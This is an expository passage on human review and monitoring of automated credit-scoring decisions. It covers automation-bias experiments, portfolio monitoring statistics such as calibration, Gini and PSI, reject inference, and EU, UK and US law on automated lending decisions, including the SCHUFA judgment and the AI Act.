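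*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model and found that they did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy. People relied more on the predictions, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. They also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more. A bank that adds a fluent explanation to each score may therefore slow its reviewers down and lead them to agree with the score more often.

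*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. This could help an officer who wrongly dismisses a sound score, but supporting explanations give reasons to accept a score even when it is unsound.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI system was unreliable when it was wrong. It also reports that people were more likely to question a decision when a visual and a written explanation conflicted. When the decision was right and only the explanation was flawed, most people tried to reconcile the explanation with the decision. An officer might likewise invent a way to make sense of a strange reason for a refusal.

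In the experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easy enough to check. This may explain the mixed results. For example, "Refused because of a default in 2023", with a link to the bureau record, makes the decision easier to check, while "Refused because of an unfavourable behavioural profile" gives the officer nothing to check.

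The most direct evidence on loans comes from Green and Chen's study, where explanations were among the presentations that did not help online workers judge the model. The workers were not credit professionals and had no original documents to check the explanations against.

### Deciding before seeing the score

An analyst who forms her own view before seeing the score can't simply copy it, and if the two disagree, she knows that she or the model may have missed something. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, refers to such designs as "cognitive forcing functions", changes to an interface that prompt people to think before they accept advice. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best,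 so a lender that let its staff choose the software might end up with a less effective design.

Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion does not stop people from giving up a correct answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who decided first switched to the AI's suggestion in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad. Green and Chen also tried this order with loan applications, and it worked no better than their other presentations.

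A complete assessment before every score would take up much of the time that the model saves. A lender could instead ask the analyst to record only a few facts before seeing the score, such as whether the applicant's identity matches the bureau record, what the applicant earns, and how much the applicant would have left each month. The analyst can answer these questions without having to predict default better than the model.

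In Tian Lu's field experiment, which is closer to everyday lending, encouraging loan officers to question AI recommendations improved their decisions. This achieved more than the word "Verify" did in the simulator, perhaps because questioning a recommendation means looking for a reason it might be wrong.

A lender could also remove the reward for agreeing quickly. Manzey and colleagues discuss a study by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated aid carried out its plan after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. Operators using it spent more time checking than those with a less automated aid, because approving early gained them nothing. Differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret. A bank could try the idea by releasing approved loans at five o'clock, however early the analyst approves them.

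### Planted errors

Airport security software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. A lender could similarly mix files with known errors into an analyst's daily work. This would give her practice, make errors less rare, and let her learn promptly whether she caught one, which almost never happens in ordinary lending. The lender could also measure what share of the planted errors she catches. If it included files known to be correct, it could measure how often she wrongly overrides the system.

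Measuring how reliably an analyst catches planted errors takes many files. An analyst who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. At five minutes a file, reviewing 100 files takes her a little over eight hours. The lender must also make sure no planted file leads to a real payment or a real enquiry at the credit bureau.

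The analyst will get better at finding the kinds of errors the bank has thought of planting, such as wrong birth dates and incomes entered as zero. Her catch rate is little evidence of how well she would find errors nobody has thought of. The spacecraft experiments are a reason to expect some benefit from planting errors, but none of the field studies of loan officers described earlier included planted errors, so we can't tell from them how large the benefit would be in lending.

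### Fewer files, better chosen

A reviewer who introduces more errors than she corrects can become useful if she sees only the files the model is uncertain about. Suppose the model flags 150 of 1,000 files as uncertain, and these contain 30 of the 50 wrong scores. The reviewer catches 60% of wrong scores and overturns 5% of sound ones. On the flagged files, she corrects 18 errors and introduces 6. If she also reviewed the other 850, she would correct another 12 but introduce about 41, because nearly all of those scores are sound.

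The German banks already work this way, but the study by Züger and colleagues did not measure how well the yellow light identifies mistakes. The nurse's file would still get a red light with high confidence because it contains someone else's default, so it would never reach the analyst. Banks can catch some of these cases with exact rules, for example by referring every refusal based on a single bureau entry to an analyst.

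Limiting how many files a reviewer reads each day leaves more time for each one. In the Chinese study, officers' decisions were less profitable in the busiest hours and before dinner. This supports a limit, but the company never tried one, so the study doesn't show where to set it. An analyst limited to 15 yellow files a day needs ten working days to read 150, so the lender has to hire a second analyst or let applicants wait.

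The number of files an analyst reviews may matter less than what else she has to do. In the gauge experiments, only people with competing tasks showed complacency. An analyst who reviews 15 files while answering the phone all day could catch fewer errors than one who reviews 25 without interruption.

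## What can be monitored across many loans that cannot be seen in one?

Someone has to count defaults over many loans to see that the default rate among borrowers like the nurse has risen from 4% to 5%. An analyst who reads 25 files can't see the change, even if she reads them without interruption.

The count has to be large before it means much. If each loan has a 4% risk of default, independently of the others, the default rate among n loans will typically miss 4% by about one standard error:

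standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 / n)

If 4% of loans normally default, the standard error of the default rate across 400 loans is 0.98 percentage points, so a rise to 5% is about one standard error. The lender would see 20 defaults instead of 16, and chance alone would produce at least 20 nearly one time in five. Across 10,000 loans the standard error is 0.196 points, so the same rise is about five standard errors, and chance alone would almost never produce 500 defaults when 400 are expected.

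A lender that waits until a change reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking it seriously, needs about 1,540 loans. At 100 loans a month, making that many takes more than 15 months, and seeing who defaults takes another year.

The formula also overstates how much the lender knows, because defaults aren't independent. When a large local employer closes, many borrowers miss payments together. A rise of five standard errors rules out chance misfortune among individual borrowers, but it could still come from a bad year that affected them all.

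### A correct total with wrong parts

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual defaults. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for small British lenders such as credit unions, recommends comparing the two for parts of the portfolio as well as the whole. An invented example shows why:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
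| Low | 5,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 120 | 120 |
| High | 2,000 | 180 | 130 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 400 |

The total number of defaults matches the prediction exactly, but the low-risk band has 50 more than predicted, about five standard errors, and the high-risk band has 50 fewer, about four. The lender is charging its apparently safest borrowers too little and is probably refusing some people it should accept.

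This model has also lost much of its ranking power, the ability to put riskier borrowers below safer ones. Lenders often measure this with the Gini coefficient, which compares a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted with a randomly chosen one who repaid. It is the chance that the model put the defaulter in the riskier band, minus the chance that it put the one who repaid there. A model that guesses has a Gini of 0, and a perfect one has a Gini of 100%. The Gini across these three bands was 17%, but would have been 34% if defaults had fallen where the model predicted. That is a relative fall of about 50%, and Fair4All Finance gives a fall of 10% as an example of a change that deserves investigation.

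A model can also rank borrowers well but be badly calibrated. The US deposit insurer's credit card examination manual, FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, text dated March 2007), gives the example of a score at which a credit bureau expects one in 20 borrowers to go bad but the bank finds that five in 20 do. If the scores still rank borrowers correctly, the bank only needs to change the default rate it attaches to each score, which is much less work than building a new model.

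### When different people apply

A model can go wrong because the people applying are no longer like the people whose records the lender used to build it. Lenders look for this with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each score band now with the share expected from the original data:

PSI = sum over score bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

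Suppose the lender expected 20% of applicants in the high-risk band, 50% in the medium band and 30% in the low-risk band, and now finds 30%, 50% and 20%:

- High: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.0405
- Medium: (0.50 − 0.50) × ln(0.50/0.50) = 0
- Low: (0.20 − 0.30) × ln(0.20/0.30) = 0.0405

The index is about 0.08. The usual rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and more than 0.25 as a substantial one. Yet if these bands default at 9%, 4% and 2%, and the lender accepts everyone, the overall default rate rises from 4.4% to 5.1%, or 70 more defaults in 10,000 loans. The model may have predicted the whole increase, since it put the extra applicants in the high-risk band. The index measures how much the mix of applicants has changed, but it does not measure whether the model still works for them.

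The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of applicants. With 100 applicants spread over ten equal bands, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, can flag trivial changes when there are many applicants. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender whose 100,000 customers go from 50% to 50.5% men. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, although nobody would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. The paper suggests a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions, which bank managers can understand without knowing statistics. In the earlier example, the overlap is 90% because one applicant in ten has moved to another band.

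None of these measures shows why a shift happened. If a new lender checks everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign, everybody gains an enquiry. A scorecard that takes off points for recent enquiries, as the nurse's does, will then rate them all as riskier although their finances haven't changed. Two shifts can also cancel out, so that applicants' incomes and debts both rise but the average score stays the same.

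Lenders can catch such cases by testing each variable separately, which is manageable with a twelve-item scorecard. With 400 variables and a 5% false-alarm rate, each monthly test would produce about 20 false alarms. With 20,000 variables it would produce about 1,000, and someone would have to separate them from the real problems.

### Groups and overrides

A model can be accurate for borrowers overall but wrong about a small group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 borrowers have recently arrived in Germany, and the model predicts that 40 of them will default, but only 20 do. The shortfall of 20 is more than three standard errors for the group, but only about one for all borrowers, of whom 400 were expected to default. A lender that looks only at the total will probably miss it. If there were only 100 recent arrivals, with eight predicted defaults and four actual ones, even a lender that checked the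 group could not be confident that anything was wrong. The smaller the group, the longer a model can overestimate its risk before the lender has enough loans to detect the error.

Approval rates can be compared sooner than default counts, which take time to accumulate, but they are harder to interpret. If a lender approves 60% of long-term residents and 40% of recent arrivals, the gap may only reflect differences in income or debt. Default counts are more informative. If the recent arrivals who get loans default half as often as predicted, the model overstates their risk, and some of the recent arrivals the lender rejected would probably have repaid. A lender that doesn't record who is a recent arrival can't make either comparison.

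Overrides also form patterns that no single file shows. If officers at one branch reverse 30% of red lights and officers elsewhere reverse 5%, the branch may have unusual customers, or its staff may be doing favours. Loan outcomes can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants against a red light, the model predicts 24 defaults among them, and 14 occur. That is a little more than two standard errors below the prediction, which suggests that the officers have relevant information that the model lacks. The same test can't be applied to applicants they turned down despite a green light, because those applicants have no loan outcomes to compare with the prediction.

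The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score. This is fair if the model predicts well, which is the condition the FDIC's manual attaches to its call for caution. Overrides also distort tests of the model. If officers approve only the red-light applicants who have a good explanation, these borrowers will default less often than predicted, and the model will look too harsh even if it is right about red-light applicants in general.

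### Before the defaults come in

Lenders usually wait 12 to 18 months to judge a model that scores applications, so a test in December 2026 covers people who applied in 2025. To find out sooner, Fair4All Finance suggests counting the borrowers who fall two payments behind within six months. This works only as long as early arrears lead to default about as often as before. If the lender starts phoning late payers in the first week, fewer will fall two payments behind, but borrowers may be no less likely to default.

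Lenders can also run a second model on the same applicants and compare the results. Suppose the bank's own model predicts that 3% of self-employed applicants will default, and a bureau score implies 6%. The difference doesn't show which estimate is wrong, but an analyst who reads 30 of those applicants' files is more likely to find a problem than one who reads 30 files at random.

Frequent tests produce false alarms. If the lender sets its warning limits so that a sound model stays inside them 90% of the time, that model will still breach them about one month in ten, and has a 72% chance of at least one breach in a year. A run of breaches therefore matters more than a single one, because a sound model would exceed the upper limit in two given consecutive months only about one time in 400.

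### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

All the tests that use defaults leave out the people the lender refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that lenders build and evaluate their models on applicants they accepted, although the models have to score everyone who applies. Reject inference is the attempt to fill this gap by estimating how refused applicants would have repaid.

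Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores close to 580 and officers approve 600 of them, of whom 24, or 4%, default. The simplest method assumes that the other 400 would have defaulted at the same rate, which adds 16 defaults. This is reasonable if the officers chose between applicants on facts that the model also uses, or for reasons unconnected with repayment. If they turned away people whose jobs sounded insecure, the true rate among the 400 might have been 10%, which adds 40. The lender can't tell from the records of the 600 which rate is right. Without an assumption about the other 400, it knows only that lending to everyone would have produced between 24 and 424 defaults.

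The problem is worse below the cut-off. If the lender refuses everyone who scores under 560, it has no borrowers in that range to compare with, so it has to assume that the pattern it sees at higher scores continues below 560.

Some checks on refused applicants are close to circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a scorecard built on approved applicants to 264 refused ones. None scored as low-risk, which the study treats as evidence that the refusals reflected real risk and that the scorecard can be extended to new kinds of applicant. But nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. A scorecard can agree with earlier decisions because both rest on the same mistaken idea of a good borrower.

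Kozodoi and colleagues tested a more careful method, which infers outcomes only for selected refused applicants and adds them to the data used to build the model. The potential gain was modest. They found more promise by far in correcting the model's evaluation for the missing applicants, which gives the lender a less inflated estimate of how well the model works.

A lender could replace the guess with evidence by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. If 200 such borrowers default at 10% and each default costs 5,000 euros, the lender loses 100,000 euros, before counting interest from the 180 who repay. The estimated default rate would still have a standard error of about two percentage points. The FDIC dismisses the idea as too expensive and possibly harmful, and it would also harm borrowers who can't repay. But without such a test, a lender has no direct evidence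 of how much its refusals cost.

### Who does the testing

The further reviewers are from a credit model's developers, the less they look at the model itself and the more they look at what others have written about it. In a large bank, the developers first test the model on loans they did not use to build it. Validators who had no part in building it then examine its design, data and results. American supervisors call this kind of criticism "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says it requires people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Internal auditors generally don't repeat the validators' tests, but judge whether the work was rigorous and whether the bank followed its own policies. According to the FDIC, examiners review selected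 parts of the bank's validation work rather than validating models themselves.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued new US guidance for this work. It replaces SR 11-7, which had applied since 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

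The new guidance is looser. It is expected to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for not following it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The guidance covers machine-learned credit models but not generative or agentic AI. If a bank uses a language model to summarise payslips and a tree model to score them, the guidance covers only the tree model, and the bank has to work out its own controls for the language model.

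A supplier may refuse to reveal the code of a model it sells to a bank. The bank should still check how the model performs on its own customers. The FDIC told examiners to pay particular attention to banks that trusted a supplier just because the rest of the industry did.

Two later changes affect what examiners look for. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the two agencies told examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks. Wrongly refusing an applicant costs a bank very little, so examiners may now have less reason to look for such errors. In November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework covers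 credit decisions and that monitoring may address rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. Like the April guidance, the framework sets no enforceable standards.

### Who notices when the alarm fails?

The question that Bainbridge asked about alarms in industrial plants applies to monitoring reports too, because a report can fail quietly.

In 2022, for example, a code change on one of the American credit bureau Equifax's servers led to wrong scores from 17 March to 8 April, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. The American consumer finance regulator, CFPB (2025), found that lenders had received inaccurate credit attributes as well as scores, so the error could also have entered lenders' own models as false data. Legal Newsline's *Equifax settles with NY attorney general over inaccurate credit score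 reporting* reports that Equifax discovered the error in March but did not notify lenders until that summer. A $100 million settlement may include about 4 million people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026), and some scores reportedly fell by more than 20 points. Equifax denies wrongdoing.

*Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans* (Singhal, 2022) quotes the company's 2022 statement that there had been "no shift in the vast majority of scores". This was meant to reassure, but it is also why a lender might not have noticed the error. Suppose such an error moves 2.5% of a lender's applicants from the low-risk to the medium-risk band and another 2.5% from medium to high. The shares in the high, medium and low-risk bands go from 20/50/30 to 22.5/50/27.5, and the stability index is 0.005,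 a twentieth of the lowest warning level.

The bureau could set up a better alarm by scoring the same few thousand test files every morning and comparing the results with stored ones. Because the files never change, chance variation can't explain a difference, so any difference, however small, means that something in the system has changed. The test would still miss a fault that affects only a kind of file the bureau didn't include.

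Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for its effects until it is too late. Lenders do something similar when they adjust the cut-off to keep losses on target, which the FDIC describes as one of the most common responses to a weakening model. As the model gets worse at ranking applicants, the lender raises the cut-off and the default rate stays at 4%, but more and more people who would have repaid are turned away. Only someone who also follows the Gini and the approval rate will see the problem.

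Bainbridge thought that some situations call for "alarms on alarms". A bank could build one by feeding its monitoring system data with a known fault, such as monthly incomes recorded as yearly, and seeing whether a warning appears and whether anyone acts on it. Checking whether anyone acts matters because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as she observed of operators who have to keep a log. A committee that has approved 36 green reports in a row is in much the same position as people watching reliable gauges. Aggregate monitoring gives people far better information than a single file, but someone still has to pay attention to it.

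### One wrong refusal among 100,000 applications

The tests are weakest for the nurse whose file contains somebody else's default, because the model calculated her score correctly from the data it had and the lender, having refused her, has no repayment record for her loan. Even if 100 in 100,000 applicants are refused this way, the approval rate falls only from 60% to 59.9%, a drop of less than one standard error.

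A bank could look for such mistakes by drawing 500 refusals at random and comparing each with the applicant's identity documents. If 100 of about 40,000 refusals result from a mix-up, the sample will contain one or two on average, but there is a 29% chance that it contains none. Finding one would warn the bank that there are others but would not identify them. The bank will discover the nurse's case only if she is in the sample, an exact check on dates of birth stops her file, or she complains.

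## What does the law ask of the human reviewer?

If the nurse complains that the bank refused her because of someone else's default, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, may entitle her to have a person review the case. Article 22 also gives the bank a reason to involve a person before it refuses her.

### How a person takes a decision outside Article 22

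Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted Article 22 strictly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so a lender can break it even if no applicant objects.

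A lender may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant give their point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Automation is arguably never "necessary" for a loan contract, since a person could decide instead. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording under which an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it.

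Lenders can also avoid Article 22 because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. It applies if software refuses the nurse and nobody looks at her file, but not if a loan officer reads the recommendation and her payslips before refusing her. In the second case, neither the prohibition nor the right to human intervention applies, although the rest of the GDPR does. A bank therefore has a legal reason to have an employee review the score before it refuses someone, even if the employee never changes the outcome.

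European data protection authorities warned in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If front-desk staff at German banks have no authority to decide clear cases, as HIIG reports, their presence should not count as human involvement. But the guidelines set no minimum time per file or share of overrides, and an officer could have the required authority and competence and still just follow the system's recommendation.

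### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

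The CJEU applied three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that "decision" was broad enough to cover calculating someone's probability of repaying. SCHUFA's software made that calculation automatically. Whether the effects were significant depended on what lenders did with the result, and the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing a score is an automated decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

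The judges wanted to close a gap that could have left OQ without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say that it had merely done preparatory work and owed her no explanation. The bank might owe her one, but it generally would not have the information to give it.

The ruling makes nominal review much less useful as a way around Article 22. If an employee signs every refusal but almost never departs from a low bureau score, her signature may make the bank's refusal look like a human decision. The score is still an automated decision, though, and the bureau needs one of Article 22's three exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

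The judges gave no threshold for "strongly". As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the bank's behaviour. A bureau's legal position can therefore depend on customers' practices that it may never see. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. The first refuses 970, which fits "almost all cases". The second refuses 600, and nobody can tell from the judgment whether that is enough.

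A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence that a bank relies on the score. People with low scores often have low incomes or heavy debts, so an officer who had never seen the score might have refused 900 of the first bank's 1,000 applicants. A court could learn more from the files in which the officer's own evidence contradicted the score.

The case involved a bureau, a lender and an applicant. The judges did not rule on a bank that runs its own model and has an employee approve the results. Their worry about circumvention seems to apply to such a bank too, but the main question there is still whether the employee's involvement is real.

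### A right to an explanation

A right to contest a score is of little use to someone who doesn't know what produced it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with this problem. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information she received even suggested she was creditworthy.

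An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The CJEU instead held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The agency still had to give an explanation even if its method was complex.

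For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how much different data would have changed the result. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

Such an explanation could help the nurse more than an analyst. Suppose the bank tells her that her estimated risk would have been 4% instead of 18% without the default recorded in 2023. The analyst sees the same sentence and has no reason to doubt the record, but the nurse knows that she never defaulted. The GDPR also gives her access to the recorded data, so she can check whether they are correct.

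This works less well for an error that no applicant would recognise. If the model combines 400 variables, the bank could describe many changes that would have led to approval, and it might choose one unrelated to the mistake.

### What the AI Act adds

Whether a person took part in the decision matters under the GDPR, but the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classifies scoring systems by their purpose. AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score are "high-risk", meaning they are legal but subject to special requirements. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, adding a reviewer does not change this classification.

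Under the draft, the category excludes software whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, such as a tool that spots forged payslips. It also excludes systems that assess only companies and those that a bank uses solely to monitor its exposure after lending. The category includes a credit bureau's score even though another firm uses it to make the decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a credit agency that shares its scores with lenders.

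Some older scoring software may fall outside the Act. The Act's preamble excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people, which is how interviewees in the German study described the traffic-light software. Article 22, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

The duty of human oversight is in Article 14. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. The rules for the organisations that use the systems are on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the user the "deployer":

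| Who | Main oversight duties |
|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, override it and stop it |
| Provider | Enable reviewers to remain aware that they may rely on the output too much ("automation bias") |
| Deployer | Give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Deployer | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use |

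Neither article places a duty on the reviewer herself. If a loan officer follows a wrong score because she has two minutes per file, the complaint under the Act is against her employer, which must give her the necessary support. A bank, however, counts as meeting the deployer's duty to monitor the system if it follows the governance rules in existing financial law.

A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. A bureau that runs its own scoring system also seems to be both, but the person best placed to notice an error in the nurse's file works at the bank. If the bank buys the score and uses no AI system of its own, it is unclear whether the Act requires anyone at the bank to oversee the score.

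The Act also does not require a second person to check credit scores. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's study, pairs of students sharing the job made about as many errors as students working alone, so a second reviewer would probably add little.

### Duties that do not apply yet

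These oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a week before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed them. They will now apply to credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on a fixed date.

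Even then, many models may stay outside the rules for a while. According to Cuatrecasas, a system lawfully on the market before the deadline does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. For a lender that refits its model every year, how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on whether new weights count as a significant change in design.

The amendment also softened a duty that matters to reviewers now. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough, and the law doesn't require any particular person to reach a specific level.

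### Can a law make people aware of a bias?

The AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, who studied how automation bias came to be included. The legislative record contains little explanation of why it was. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that a human in the loop can't always act as a corrective, but the final preamble omits this warning.

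Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. The provider must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where workload, incentives and organisation help cause it. A provider can add a page about the bias to its manual but can't reduce the number of files an analyst must finish each day.

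They also doubt that authorities can enforce the duty. To show that a reviewer relied too much on a score, an authority would need to know what she should have decided, and nobody knows that for many decisions. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it.

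The experiments support their doubts about awareness. Skitka's lesson about errors helped somewhat, but her "Verify" prompt and the Joint Research Centre's warning about a discriminatory model seem to have had little effect. A provider could comply with the wording of Article 14 by giving reviewers a warning that changes little.

How strict the duty is in practice will depend on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possibilities, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist might confirm that the screen has an override button and that the analyst attended a course, but would have to plant errors to find out whether the analyst catches them.

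### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the loan experiment with Chen, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assign tasks that the evidence suggests people can't perform. A government can then adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the person supervising it as a safeguard. This gives the public a false sense of security and shifts the blame for mistakes from the officials and companies who chose the algorithm to the employee who supervises it.

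Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review that justification before the agency adopted the algorithm. For a bank, this would mean testing reviewers on files with known errors before citing them as a safeguard.

His argument is about governments and applies only partly to lenders. A bank customer can sometimes go to a competitor, though that doesn't help if every competitor uses the same bureau. Showing that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is also hard, because it requires knowing whether the organisation would have dropped or improved the system without them. And some reviewers catch errors, as the child-welfare hotline workers did when a fault corrupted the scores they used.

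Green's criticism applies more strongly to Article 22 than to the AI Act, because involving a person removes legal protections under Article 22. An ineffective reviewer can therefore leave the applicant worse off than no reviewer would. The AI Act's requirements for providers, such as those on data quality and accuracy, apply whether or not anyone reviews the scores.

### Why keep a reviewer at all?

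The best case for human review concerns what happens after the decision. Take again the bank where 100 of 40,000 refusals result from confusing two people, so that a random check finds about one such error in every 400 files. Now suppose that half of the 100 wrongly refused applicants complain, and so do 1% of the others:

share of complaints with a mix-up = 50 / (50 + 399) = 11%

An analyst who reads complaints will find an error in about one file in nine. Complaints also give the analyst evidence that is missing from the model and the monitoring reports, because applicants can say that a default isn't theirs and prove who they are. The other 50 people never complain and so get no help, which is a reason to give everyone a clear explanation of their refusal.

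The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, strengthens this kind of review. It covers credit assessments that involve automated processing, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign the decision. A consumer can ask for an explanation, give her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A hearing is useful even when the data are correct, because it can bring out soft information, such as the severance pay that the software ignored. The reviewer will still refuse some applicants, but only after listening to their reasons.

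Responsibility is a weaker reason for human review unless the reviewer has real control. The GDPR already makes the organisation answerable for how it handles personal data and requires it to be able to show that it follows the rules. A named reviewer gives the applicant someone to turn to, but a reviewer who can't change the decision is only the "liability sponge" that Crootof and colleagues describe.

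### Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A loan officer's routine signature should therefore not be enough to count as meaningful involvement. The lender also needs the signature less, because UK law now allows most solely automated decisions. When a lender makes one, it must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

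American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't require a human to review the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the bureau that supplied it. She can then dispute an entry in the report, and the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days.

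These duties are the same whether software or a loan officer refused her. In the United States, the nurse would probably learn that the refusal was based on a default and could get the bureau to remove it. But neither law requires anyone at the lender to reconsider her application, so she might have to apply again.
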